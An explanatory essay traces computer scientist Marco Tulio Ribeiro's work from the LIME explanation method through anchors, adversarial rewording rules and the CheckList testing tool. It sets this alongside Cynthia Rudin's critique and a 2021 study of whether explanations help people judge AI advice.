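# Marco Tulio Ribeiro's changing view of what explanation methods can offer

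## What did Ribeiro first expect explanations to do?

Marco Tulio Ribeiro is a computer scientist best known as the first author of LIME, a 2016 method that explains single predictions of machine learning models. He developed it as a doctoral student at the University of Washington, and in 2025 it was still among the most prominent methods of its kind, according to the survey *Which LIME Should I Trust?*. His view of explanations matters because he later helped test whether they work. By 2025 he was at Microsoft AI, where he co-wrote *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025).

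A machine learning model finds patterns in examples and uses them to make predictions about new cases. Many of these models are black boxes. In an August 2016 interview on the Data Skeptic podcast, *Trusting Machine Learning Models with LIME*, Ribeiro described a black box as a system whose internals are completely hidden from the person using it. He added that researchers also use the term for models they can inspect but can't understand in practice, such as a neural network too large for anyone to follow unit by unit. A post-hoc explanation is an account of such a model's prediction that a separate method produces after training. For a spam filter, it might be a list of the five words that contributed most to a message being blocked.

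Developers usually judge a model by its held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on data they set aside from training. Ribeiro began from the view that this number can mislead. His favourite example was 20 newsgroups, a collection of messages from 1990s discussion groups that researchers had long used as a benchmark, where one task is to tell messages about atheism from messages about Christianity. He told Data Skeptic that a prolific poster called Keith appears in 12% of the atheism messages and that, by coincidence, no Keith posted to the Christianity group. A model can therefore score well by looking for "Keith". Keith also appears in the held-out messages, which come from the same collection, so the score doesn't reveal the problem. In an April 2016 blog post, *LIME*, Ribeiro asked readers not to make accuracy their only measure of trust.

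In *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) distinguish trusting a prediction enough to act on it from trusting a model to behave reasonably once deployed. As an example of the first, they describe a doctor whose software predicts that a patient has flu. The explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can use their knowledge of flu to decide whether that reasoning holds up. For trust in a model, Ribeiro and his coauthors propose showing a person explanations of several predictions, chosen to represent how the model behaves overall. In both cases, people use their own knowledge to judge the model's reasons, as given in the explanation.

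### How LIME works

LIME stands for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it can explain any model.

LIME first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in an image. It then makes many copies with some of the parts switched off. For the sentence "I hate this movie", Ribeiro's blog post gives copies such as "I hate movie", "I this movie" and "I hate". For a photograph of a tree frog, a 2016 O'Reilly article by him and his co-authors shows copies with some patches turned grey. LIME runs the black box on every copy and records each prediction. It gives more weight to copies close to the original than to those with most of their parts missing. Finally, it fits a short linear model to the predictions, in which each part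 adds or subtracts a fixed amount, and presents those amounts as the explanation.

In the blog post's example, a random forest that pooled the votes of 500 decision trees gave one newsgroup message a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME gave two words from the email header, "Host" and "NNTP", weights of 0.14 and 0.12. If the explanation is right, deleting both words should lower the probability to about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and Ribeiro reported that it did.

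In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

Here x is the input to explain, f is the black box, and f(x) is the probability f assigns to the class in question. G is a family of simple models, such as short linear ones, and g is one candidate from it. πₓ measures how close an altered copy is to x. L is g's unfaithfulness, meaning how much its outputs differ from f's on the altered copies, with close copies counting most. Ω(g) is the complexity of g, for instance the number of words it uses. "Argmin" means the candidate with the smallest total of L and Ω(g), and that candidate is the explanation, ξ(x).

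In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues tested, L is a weighted sum of squared errors,

L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

where z is an altered copy and z′ is the list of ones and zeros recording which parts of it remain. Closeness is πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), with D a distance and σ a width that sets how quickly distant copies stop counting. Complexity works as a cap: Ω is zero up to K words and infinite beyond that. Searching every combination of words would take too long, so the program first picks K of them with a standard selection method, Lasso, and then fits their weights by least squares.

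The method relies on a model being roughly linear around one input, even if it is too complicated to summarise as a whole. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't always true. If the model is highly non-linear even near that input, no short linear explanation will be faithful. The explanation can also fail because of the parts it is built from. For example, patches of an image can't explain why a model labels sepia photographs "retro", because the model is responding to tone across the whole picture. The researchers proposed measuring how well the explanation matches the model on the altered copies and showing the result to users, to warn them when the match is poor.

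They also checked faithfulness on models simple enough for the right answer to be known. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to use at most ten words per review, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. That is a good result, but the test was easy because models this simple can be understood without LIME. Ten years later, Lei, Kacker and Kuhn (2026), in *ABLE*, still gave instability and poor local fidelity as the reasons to replace methods like LIME. Ribeiro's own group raised a different problem within months, when Singh, Ribeiro and Guestrin (2016) wrote in slides for a November talk that linear explanations give a "general idea" but are not precise about what one could change without changing the prediction. Ribeiro's later if-then rules, called anchors, were meant to fill that gap.

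To help people decide whether to trust a whole model, the companion method SP-LIME explains many predictions and scores each word by its importance across all of them. It then builds a small set of examples, each time adding the one whose explanation has the highest total score for words not yet covered.

### Three experiments with people

Ribeiro and colleagues tested people as well as code, and the design of these experiments decides how much they can support.

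In the first, people chose between two classifiers for the atheism and Christianity messages. One had learned from the raw newsgroup data, including headers and names. The other was the same kind of classifier, trained after the researchers had removed many of the features that would not carry over to other texts. To test both on new text, the researchers gathered 819 web pages on each topic. The raw classifier scored 94.0% on held-out data but 57.3% on the web pages, where guessing would score about 50%. The cleaned one scored 88.6% and 69.0%, so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the model that did worse on the web pages.

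The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online market for small paid tasks, who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. Each saw six documents, with up to six highlighted words from each classifier side by side, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. The test had four versions, with 100 people in each. The highlighted words came either from LIME or from a simpler "greedy" method that removes influential words until the prediction flips, and the documents were picked either at random or by SP-LIME. People did well in all four versions, and best with LIME and the documents SP-LIME picked. Ribeiro told Data Skeptic that they picked the right classifier 89% of the time.

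This is strong evidence that showing people the words helps, but weaker evidence for LIME in particular, because the greedy method also worked. All four groups saw some kind of explanation, and the comparison was with what accuracy figures alone would recommend, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have done with just the documents and the predictions.

The second experiment tested whether non-experts could repair the worse classifier. Workers looked at ten documents with ten highlighted words each and marked words the model should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained the model. Ten people did the first round, five new people then worked on each of the ten resulting classifiers, and a third round produced 250 classifiers. A round took 3.6 minutes on average, so each repaired classifier took just under 11 minutes of work, spread over three people. Ribeiro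 said in the interview that accuracy on the web pages rose from about 57% to about 72%. The workers got better results than he did when he cleaned the data himself with hand-written search patterns and without LIME.

The workers largely agreed with each other. With SP-LIME choosing the documents, they removed about 200 words along each path, and 174 of them were each chosen by at least half of the workers. This is perhaps the most persuasive of the three experiments, because it measures a model's accuracy on pages the workers had never seen rather than anyone's opinion of the model. But it relies on faults that an ordinary reader can recognise, such as a model treating "Keith" as relevant to atheism. Ribeiro acknowledged this limit in the interview, saying he did not know how useful LIME would be for genome data, where people have few intuitions.

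In the third experiment, which became the famous one, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier. They used 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow. They then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier labelled one husky on snow "wolf" and one wolf without snow "husky". The students said whether they trusted the model to work in the real world, why, and what they thought it was using to tell wolves from huskies. Then they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again.

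Of the 27, 10 trusted the model before seeing the explanations and 3 did afterwards. The number who mentioned snow or background as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25, as judged by the majority of three independent readers.

Most of these students distrusted the model before they saw any explanation, so the drop in trust comes from only seven people. No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, and being asked the same question twice can itself make a person suspicious. Repeated questioning is less likely to account for the snow result. The number of students who gave the right answer, snow, rose from 12 to 25 out of 27 after the explanations showed it to them directly.

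All three experiments measured only justified distrust. In each, the researchers knew that the classifier had a flaw, and success meant that people noticed it, removed it or preferred a model with less of it. A method that made people suspicious of everything would have done just as well on the trust question in the husky study. Ribeiro recognized this limit. When the Data Skeptic host asked whether trust was measurable, he answered that he did not know, and later said, "It's easy to measure when you can't trust it". For a model that deserved trust, he could think of no better test than whether people would use it or pay for it.

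Ribeiro also expected explanations to increase trust in models that work. In the same interview, he said LIME was "also, for when things are working". No doctor would operate because a program output "surgery, 90%", he said, but a doctor shown the symptoms and a similar case might. He also described a photograph of a dog that seems to be playing an acoustic guitar. Google's Inception image classifier ranked "electric guitar" first, and LIME highlighted the fretboard, which looks much the same on both instruments. Ribeiro said he still trusted the model because it was doing sensible things. His reaction may be reasonable, but it is one person's reaction to one picture, and the 2016 experiments didn't test whether the models that gain trust this way deserve it.

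In one simulation, Ribeiro and colleagues scored both kinds of mistake, trusting a bad prediction and rejecting a good one. They declared a random quarter of the words untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those words changed it. A simulated user then applied the same rule to the explanation alone. With LIME, this user rarely made either mistake and did better than with the rival methods. The explanations therefore contained the information needed for well-placed trust, at least for these models. Later user studies examined whether people would use it that way.

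Some readers would now call the goal "calibrated trust", meaning trust that rises and falls with how reliable a model is. The phrase appears in neither the LIME paper nor the interview, though the idea is close to what Ribeiro described. When the host asked what could go wrong with too much trust or too little, Ribeiro discussed only too much. His example was a model for pneumonia patients that had learned that asthma lowers the risk of death. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively. If hospitals had used the model to decide whom to send home, patients could have died.

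### Explaining any model, or using only models people can read

The pneumonia story is awkward for LIME because it raises the question of why people shouldn't always use models they can inspect. Researchers caught the asthma rule because they had a model made of readable rules, and by Ribeiro's account, the hospital project ended up with a model people could inspect.

In the workshop position paper *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) argue that readable models sacrifice too much, mainly accuracy. To judge whether a sentence is positive or negative, a model has to handle a huge vocabulary and interactions such as negation, which no short list of rules will do well. If the explanation is separate from the model, the model can be as complicated as the task requires.

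The rest of their case is practical. Different people need different explanations. They cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who patiently worked through 29,050. With a separate explainer, the form and length of an explanation can change without changing the model. The explanation can use words even when the model uses word embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. A company can replace its model without retraining its staff to read a new kind of explanation, and it can compare the old and new models in the same terms.

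Their example of that last point also shows that a common format can hide how words work in combination. They explain how two very different classifiers handle the sentence "This is not bad." For the neural network, LIME gives positive weight to both "not" and "bad", but Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the combination of the two words makes the sentence positive. A reader who saw only the weights could conclude that the network treats "bad" as positive on its own.

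Ribeiro and colleagues describe other difficulties in the position paper. Explanations of single predictions may be inconsistent with one another, because a flexible model can use the same feature differently for different inputs. It is also hard to explain the whole model, or to turn a user's complaint into a fix beyond deleting words. They accept that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation, and that a readable model may be the better choice when it is just as accurate.

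Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that last case is the normal one for decisions that matter. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018, final version 2019), she attacks post-hoc explanation as a whole, without naming LIME or Ribeiro. She calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, above all for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages, debts and prior arrests. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the results and correct the data brought significant gains. In FICO's 2018 credit-scoring contest, entrants were supposed to build a black box and then explain it, but readable models performed just as well.

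Rudin's best-known example is a good argument against secrecy but weaker evidence that simple models can match complicated ones. She compares COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again, with a three-rule model. COMPAS takes more than 130 factors, while the three-rule model uses only age, sex and prior offences and has similar error rates on data from Broward County, Florida. But COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps it secret, and Rudin says it would probably be readable if published.

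She also has a theoretical reason to expect readable models to exist. Many datasets have a large set of models that predict almost equally well, which she calls the Rashomon set. She argues that a larger and more varied set is more likely, though not certain, to include a simple model.

Rudin's other main argument is that post-hoc explanations cannot be completely faithful to the model. An explanation that matched the model perfectly would be the model, and nobody would need the original, so every post-hoc explanation is wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, the user cannot tell which 10% is wrong. Worse, an explanation can match the predictions and still give the wrong reasons for them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history, both of which are correlated with race. A second model could imitate it well using race, and would then wrongly explain that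 a defendant is high-risk for being black, even though the original model did not use race.

Ribeiro and colleagues had already accepted this premise, writing that an explanation often can't be completely faithful without describing the whole model. They settled for an explanation that is faithful near one input, with a measure of how faithful it is. Rudin's race example also applies somewhat less to LIME than to the explanations she has in mind, because LIME turns off parts of an input and measures how the model's output changes, while the imitation she describes can rely on correlations in the data. LIME's explanations are still approximations, which users have to accept partly on trust.

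Rudin therefore proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody should deploy a black box when a readable model performs as well. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), she and her co-authors say the deployer should have to prove that no such model exists. She concedes that readable models take expertise and difficult computation to build, that companies would earn less from them, and that a mandate applied too broadly could drive firms out of areas where machine learning would do good.

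Rudin and Ribeiro would both use a readable model when it is as accurate as a black box, but they disagree about how often that happens, and they draw on different kinds of data. Rudin's examples are mostly tables of records, though for images she can point to a network that classifies birds by comparing them with typical heads and feathers and is about as accurate as the black box it came from. Ribeiro's examples are text and photographs. For text in 2016, his argument was stronger, because a model with five or ten word weights is no use for judging the tone of a review.

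Ribeiro and Rudin agree more about using explanations to find faults than Rudin's title suggests. She describes a medical network that had picked up on the word "portable" in x-ray images, which describes the equipment and has nothing to do with the patient's lungs. She writes that with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", the problem would never have gone unnoticed. The husky study involved the same kind of fault, and the 2016 experiments support using explanations to find such faults. Her objection applies to the doctor with the flu patient, who has to act on one prediction and needs the explanation of that prediction to be right. All three experiments with people were about trust in a model, and none required participants to act on a single prediction.

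## Why did he turn from explaining predictions to testing behaviour?

Between 2016 and 2020, Ribeiro's main work shifted from explaining single predictions to testing how models behave across many inputs. He and his coauthors gave technical reasons for the steps in this shift, mostly that earlier methods would miss certain faults. They never wrote that explanations had failed, so it is an inference that he changed his mind more broadly in these years.

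Ribeiro took the first step in November 2016, when he, Singh and Guestrin pointed out in *Nothing Else Matters* that LIME's users can't tell where a linear explanation stops applying. Their example was a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000. LIME's weights gave some idea why the model put one person below that amount, but users couldn't tell whether the same reasons applied to anyone else.

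This can mislead. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a sentence contains both "not" and "bad", and 0 otherwise. The best linear fit to the four possible cases, weighted equally, starts at −0.25 and adds 0.5 for each of the two words present.

| Words present | Model's output | Linear fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −0.25 |
| "not" only | 0 | 0.25 |
| "bad" only | 0 | 0.25 |
| Both | 1 | 0.75 |

Someone who sees only the weights learns that "not" adds 0.5 and may expect "not good" to score high. The model gives it 0. LIME would count the cases closest to the original sentence more heavily, which would change the numbers, but "not" would still get a positive weight.

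The rule "if 'not' and 'bad' are both present, the output is 1" avoids the problem. It is right whenever it applies, and it clearly doesn't apply to "not good", so the reader knows not to guess the output for that phrase.

### Anchors

Ribeiro and his coauthors called such rules anchors, and Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, defined them formally. Let f be the black box, x the input to explain, and A a rule that x satisfies. D is a procedure that generates altered versions of x, and D(z|A) generates only versions z that satisfy the rule. Then

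prec(A) = E over z from D(z|A) of [1 if f(z) = f(x), otherwise 0]

cov(A) = E over z from D of [1 if z satisfies A, otherwise 0]

Precision is the share of altered inputs satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as x. Coverage is the share of all altered inputs that the rule applies to. The rule is an anchor if its precision is at least τ, which the researchers set at 0.95. In the invented example, if the four cases are equally likely, "not and bad" has precision 1 and coverage 1/4. "Not" alone has coverage 1/2, but it isn't an anchor because its precision is only 1/2.

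The program can't check every altered input, so it works from samples. It starts with an empty rule, adds one condition at a time and keeps the ten most precise candidates at each step. It focuses its queries to the model on the candidates that are hardest to tell apart. Among the rules that are at least 95% likely to meet the required precision τ, it returns the one with the largest coverage.

That guarantee holds only for inputs like those D produces. For text, D replaces words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech, which usually gives readable sentences. For images, it pastes another picture over everything outside the rule, which Ribeiro and colleagues admitted was "quite unrealistic".

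Anchors can also be too narrow to be useful. The income model gave one person a 0.57 probability of earning over $50,000, and the anchor for that prediction needed nine of the twelve recorded attributes. A rule that long applies to almost nobody else. The researchers wrote that LIME might be the better choice in such cases.

### Can people predict the model?

The anchors papers also used a new test for explanations. The 2016 experiments had measured whether people could catch a flawed model, while the new ones measured whether people could predict what a model would do on new inputs, whether or not the model was right. Ribeiro and colleagues wrote that people hardly understand a model if they often wrongly think they know what it will do.

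They tested this on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine learning course. In two tasks, a model used records about people to predict either their income or whether they would be arrested again after leaving prison. In the other two, a model answered questions about a picture. The students tried to predict the model's output on new cases, first without explanations and then after seeing either one LIME explanation or one anchor. The researchers told them to choose "I don't know" unless they were very confident. Precision here is the share of a student's answers that were right.

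| | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision, income | 54.8% | 68.3% | 100% |
| Precision, re-arrest | 83.1% | 98.1% | 97.8% |
| Precision, first picture | 61.5% | 57.5% | 93.0% |
| Precision, second picture | 68.4% | 76.3% | 98.9% |
| Cases answered, average of four tasks | 53% | 68% | 32% |
| Seconds per prediction, average of four tasks | 25 | 18 | 9 |

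Anchors made people faster and more precise, but people answered less than half as often as with LIME. The trade-off can be roughly estimated by multiplying precision by the share answered for each task and averaging the results. Out of 100 cases, students with no explanation got about 35 right and 18 wrong. With LIME they got 49 right and 18 wrong, and with an anchor 31 right and 1 wrong. Anchors are therefore much better if a confident mistake would be serious, but LIME is more useful if mistakes matter little, because it leads to more correct answers.

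The results were less consistent when students saw a second explanation, which happened only in the two tasks about people. On income, precision was 89.9% with LIME and 87.4% with anchors, and students with LIME still answered more cases. On re-arrest, precision fell to 72.9% with LIME but stayed at 95.8% with anchors. With 26 students, swings like these are a reason not to rely on any single number. The students preferred anchors by 21 to 5.

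### Faults that no explanation would show

An anchor is already close to a test, because anyone can check it by running the model on new inputs that satisfy it. When one model answered "dog" to a question about a photograph of a dog, the anchor was the word "What" in the question. The model also answered "dog" to "What floor is featured in this picture?" But the search for an anchor still starts from one prediction, and a person has to notice that the resulting rule is absurd.

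Later in 2018 the same three researchers began looking for faults directly. In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) studied language models that change their answer when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. They wrote that earlier debugging methods, including LIME and anchors, had "no mechanism to detect oversensitivity bugs". LIME can show that the word "color" matters in "What color is the tray?", but it only deletes words, so it would never substitute the British spelling. When the researchers changed "color" to "colour", a model that answered questions about pictures changed its answer from "pink" to "green".

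To find such faults, their program paraphrases sentences by translating them into Portuguese and French and back. It keeps the paraphrases that seem to preserve the meaning but turn a correct prediction into a wrong one. It then generalises these into search-and-replace rules, called SEARs, and picks a small set that causes many different mistakes. A person then throws out any rule that changes the meaning. The "colour" rule flipped 2.2% of the picture model's correct answers. Adding a second question mark flipped 3% for a model that answered questions about a paragraph.

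To see whether experts could do this unaided, the researchers asked 26 people with graduate training in the field to write their own rules. These rules flipped 3.0% of correct predictions on the picture task and 3.3% on a task of judging film reviews. The SEARs that the same people accepted flipped 14.2% and 10.9%, and judging SEARs took them less time than writing rules. But on the picture task they accepted, on average, fewer than nine of the 20 proposed rules, so the program often proposed rules that changed the meaning.

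The researchers then retrained the models on reworded examples. The error rate on sentences altered by the accepted rules fell from 12.6% to 1.4% for pictures and from 12.6% to 3.4% for reviews, and ordinary accuracy changed little. This shows that these particular faults were fixable, but it is weak evidence that the models had become less sensitive to wording in general, because the researchers tested them with the same rules they had used for retraining.

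The following year, *Are Red Roses Red?*, by Ribeiro, Guestrin and Singh, tested whether a model's answers agree with each other. In one example, a model correctly answered "1" to "How many birds?" about a picture, but then answered "no" to "Is there 1 bird?", "yes" to "Are there 2 birds?" and "no" to "Are there any birds?" Checking each answer separately would have marked the first as correct and missed the contradiction.

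The researchers wrote a program that takes a question with its answer and generates other questions whose answers follow from it. Crowd workers who saw only the original question and answer agreed with the program's answers about 97% of the time, so the implications were mostly sound. None of the seven models the researchers tested was consistent more than 75% of the time on average. The three models that answered questions about pictures did worst on questions like "Are there 2 birds?" after answering that there was 1. They were consistent on these only 22% to 35% of the time, while guessing would have given 50%.

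Retraining the picture models on the generated questions raised their consistency on generated questions from 72–75% to 94–95%, but only from 72–74% to 76–78% on questions written by people. The models had mostly learned the patterns of the program that generated the questions. Ribeiro and colleagues accepted that adding examples can't cover every implication or every way of asking a question.

### CheckList

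Each earlier method tested for one kind of fault. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) brought these methods together in CheckList, a procedure and software tool for testing language models. They borrowed the idea of behavioural testing from software engineering, where it means checking what a program does without looking at its code. The paper won the Best Overall Paper award at ACL 2020, a leading conference on language processing.

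In CheckList, the tester fills in a grid. The rows are capabilities that most language tasks need, and the paper suggests ten: vocabulary, synonyms and antonyms, robustness to typos, names, fairness, the order of events, negation, working out whom a pronoun refers to, who did what to whom, and logic. The columns are three types of test. The examples below come from Google's commercial sentiment model, which rates text as positive, negative or neutral.

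| Test type | What the tester does | Example | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum functionality | Writes simple cases with known answers | "I didn't love the food" should be negative | 76.4% |
| Invariance | Makes a change that shouldn't matter | Replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline should leave the prediction alone | 20.8% |
| Directional expectation | Makes a change with a predictable effect | Adding "You are lame" to a tweet shouldn't make the score more positive | 34.6% |

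In an invariance test, the tester decides in advance which changes should leave the model's prediction the same, whereas the anchor program finds which changes do. Neither invariance nor directional tests require labelled tweets, because they only compare predictions before and after a change.

Testers can write a template with slots for a negation, a positive verb and a thing, and the software fills in all the combinations. A language model suggests words for the slots. Testing many combinations matters because the model being tested may handle "didn't" but fail on "can't say I", and a handful of examples could easily miss that.

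The failures were often basic. On sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't", the commercial models from Microsoft, Google and Amazon failed at least 90% of the time. Two research models, BERT and RoBERTa, also failed simple negation tests, although they had scored 91.5% and 93.9% on the benchmark sentences containing negation. Another test used sentences like "John is not a doctor, Mary is" to check whether a reading model could identify the doctor. The model wrongly chose the man 89.1% of the time, but when the names were reversed, it wrongly chose the woman 3.2% of the time.

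Ribeiro and colleagues also tried CheckList with the team behind Microsoft's sentiment model. The team already tested the model with public benchmarks, in-house tests and customers' bug reports. In a session of about five hours, they thought of roughly 30 tests and implemented about 20 with the researchers' help. They found many bugs they hadn't known about and said they would adopt CheckList. Some of their ideas were new to the researchers, such as checking whether the model understood hashtags like "#IHateYou". The researchers running this demonstration included Ribeiro, who worked at Microsoft himself. It had no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many bugs five hours of ordinary testing would have found.

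In a controlled study, eighteen people with experience in language processing had two hours to test a version of BERT that judged whether two questions meant the same thing. Six worked unaided, six got the list of capabilities, and six got the list and the templates. Unaided testers wrote 5.8 tests on average and found 2.2 bugs they rated serious enough to fix, while those with the list and templates wrote 13.5 tests and found 6.2 such bugs.

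Most of the increase in bugs found came from the list. People who had the list but not the templates found 5.5 bugs on average. Adding the templates raised the number of cases per test from 5 to 198, but the number of bugs found rose by less than one per person. With six people in each group, that small increase could be due to chance. A reminder of what to look for seems to have helped most, and it is also the easiest part of CheckList to copy.

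Passing the tests proves little, because testers find only the faults they think to look for. The three commercial models correctly rated sentences such as "I am a black woman" as neutral, but Ribeiro and colleagues warned that this didn't mean the models were fair, "just that they are not unfair enough to fail these simple tests".

A failed test also doesn't show why the model failed. In the bird example, the researchers had to look for a clue in the training data. Numbers appeared in 12.3% of the answers but only 0.3% of the questions, so the models had probably learned to produce numbers without learning to read them. The CheckList paper lists lack of interpretability among the problems it cannot directly address, and cites LIME there.

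### Did Ribeiro give a reason?

His fullest account from these years is his doctoral dissertation, Ribeiro (2018), *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*. It covers LIME, anchors, SEARs and an early version of the consistency tests. He presents them as answers to three problems, which are that people can't see why a model made a prediction, that small changes in wording can make it fail, and that ordinary scores don't measure contradictions between its answers. He describes SEARs as another kind of explanation, aimed at finding bugs. In his terms, then, he was widening the idea of explanation, though later readers might draw a sharp line between explaining and testing.

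Ribeiro concluded his dissertation by arguing that different needs call for different explanations. Someone refused a loan might want LIME's weights, to see what they could change, while the lender's engineers might learn more from an anchor. SEARs could reveal that the system treats a "Director of Marketing" more favourably than a "Marketing Director". Ribeiro thought LIME and anchors could both miss this, and that people could overlook it even in a model simple enough to read. This is also a problem for Rudin's proposal to use readable models, since people who can inspect a model may still not think of the input that breaks it.

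In the acknowledgments he traces his interest in the subject to an internship at Google and to "the pains of trying to understand why my machine learning model was not working", so debugging was part of his interest from the start.

*Beyond Accuracy*, the CheckList paper, gives a more pointed reason. It lists LIME among evaluation methods that cover only particular tasks or a few capabilities, and so give no "comprehensive guidance on how to evaluate models". A shorter version repeated this a year later (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2021). But the list also includes Ribeiro's own SEARs and consistency tests, and the paper's main criticism was of relying on accuracy. In the slides for their conference talk on the paper, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues first ask "How do I check if my model works?" and then whether accuracy is a good enough answer.

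Ribeiro gave at least two interviews in 2020, and neither episode's published description mentions a change of mind. He discussed anchors and *Are Red Roses Red?* together in Data Skeptic's *Anchors as Explanations*, which the podcast directory Metacast dates to 28 February. He talked about CheckList with Ben Lorica in *Testing Natural Language Models*. A biography accompanying his NLP Summit talk on CheckList lists both interpretability and testing as parts of his work on communication between people and models. After joining Microsoft Research, he also presented LIME in *The Science Behind InterpretML*, a video from Microsoft's The AI Show.

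The most likely explanation, though an inference, is that Ribeiro kept the same goal but found that explanations did too little to achieve it. He wanted people to discover problems that accuracy scores don't show. With LIME, they had to be looking at the right input and recognise the fault in a list of words, whereas tests could be used to search for such inputs. His move to Microsoft can't have started the change, because he had already developed SEARs and the first consistency tests at the University of Washington.

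The idea that he had stopped believing in explanations has less support. He did write in his dissertation that he had not explicitly studied how people perceive explanations, and that people's confidence and accuracy varied dramatically with the kind of explanation they saw. He asked for more research. He also had not shown that testing was the better way to find bugs. Nobody in the CheckList study used LIME or anchors, so the study compared CheckList only with working unaided.

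## Do explanations help the people who use them?

Explanations tend to make people more willing to accept an AI's advice, but not much better at telling good advice from bad. That was the main result of a 2021 study Ribeiro co-authored, and later research mostly supports it. In 2021 and 2022 he also co-authored at least three other papers on whether explanations are accurate or useful. Other researchers led all four papers, so the findings belong to the teams and aren't a record of his personal opinion.

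### An AI about as accurate as its users

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, started from a problem with the many studies that had found people decide more accurately when an AI explains its advice. In almost every study they reviewed, the AI alone was more accurate than people, with or without its help. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, people helped by the AI 74.6%, and the AI alone 87.0%. Explanations could raise accuracy in such cases just by persuading people to defer to the AI.

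The researchers wanted to know whether explanations could help produce complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together are more accurate than either alone. This requires appropriate reliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. They picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people, so that nobody could do especially well by always following its advice or always ignoring it.

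| Task | Questions | People alone, in pilot tests | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this beer review positive or negative? | 50 | 87% | 84% |
| Is this book review positive or negative? | 50 | 85% | 84% |
| Logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test | 20 | 67% | 65% |

The researchers recruited 1,626 people on Mechanical Turk, with about 100 in each condition. Some worked alone. Others saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage. The rest also saw an explanation. For the reviews, LIME chose which words to highlight, so the study tested Ribeiro's own method. One version highlighted only the words that supported the AI's answer, and another also highlighted words for the opposite answer. An "adaptive" version showed both sides only when the AI was less confident than usual. The researchers also tried the adaptive version with phrases that one of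 them had picked by hand. They found no program that could write reasonable explanations for the LSAT, so they wrote short arguments themselves, partly from a preparation book.

In the main study, people working alone on the beer reviews were right 82% of the time, and the AI alone was right 84% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence were right 89% of the time, and those who also saw LIME's highlights for the AI's answer were right 88% of the time. On all three tasks, every group with AI help did better than both people alone and the AI alone, but no kind of explanation was significantly better than showing the confidence figure.

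The beer review experiment also seems unlikely to have missed much of a benefit by being too small. A rough calculation from the spread of people's scores suggests that LIME's highlights raised accuracy by less than one percentage point, if at all.

On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining only the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. The AI was right about 42 of the 50 beer reviews, so a gain of one percentage point on those would cancel a loss of about five points on the other eight. Overall accuracy can therefore stay the same while people get worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

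The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw an explanation of its answer were 5% more accurate than people who saw only its confidence. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most of the AI's mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so people noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. In a sample of written comments, 30% of the people who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 11% of those who worked on LSAT questions.

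With the adaptive explanations, people agreed with the AI less often when it was unsure, as the researchers had hoped, but their accuracy didn't rise significantly. Knowing that the AI may be wrong doesn't tell people the right answer, and the method didn't warn them when the AI was confident but wrong. People liked the hand-picked phrases more than the adaptive highlights, but the phrases didn't significantly improve accuracy either, so asking users which explanations they like is a poor way to find out which ones help. On the beer reviews, 53% called the phrases useful, compared with 38% for the adaptive highlights from LIME.

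The tasks were different in 2016, which may explain why these results seem to contradict the earlier experiments. In 2016 people judged a whole model that the researchers already knew was bad, so being too suspicious didn't lead them to the wrong answer. In 2021 they judged individual recommendations from a model that was usually right, so rejecting all of them would have meant losing mostly good advice.

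The mistakes were probably also harder to see. In one example, the AI rated a book review as positive although its ending made it negative, and the screen highlighted the most positive sentence. That sentence is a sensible reason to call a review positive, but the AI had given too little weight to the ending, which a reader who stopped at the highlighted sentence would not see.

Bansal and colleagues also warn against testing explanations by asking people to guess what a model will do, because explanations that help people guess may not help them make decisions. Ribeiro's 2018 experiment tested anchors this way, so it doesn't show that anchors would help anyone decide when to follow a model.

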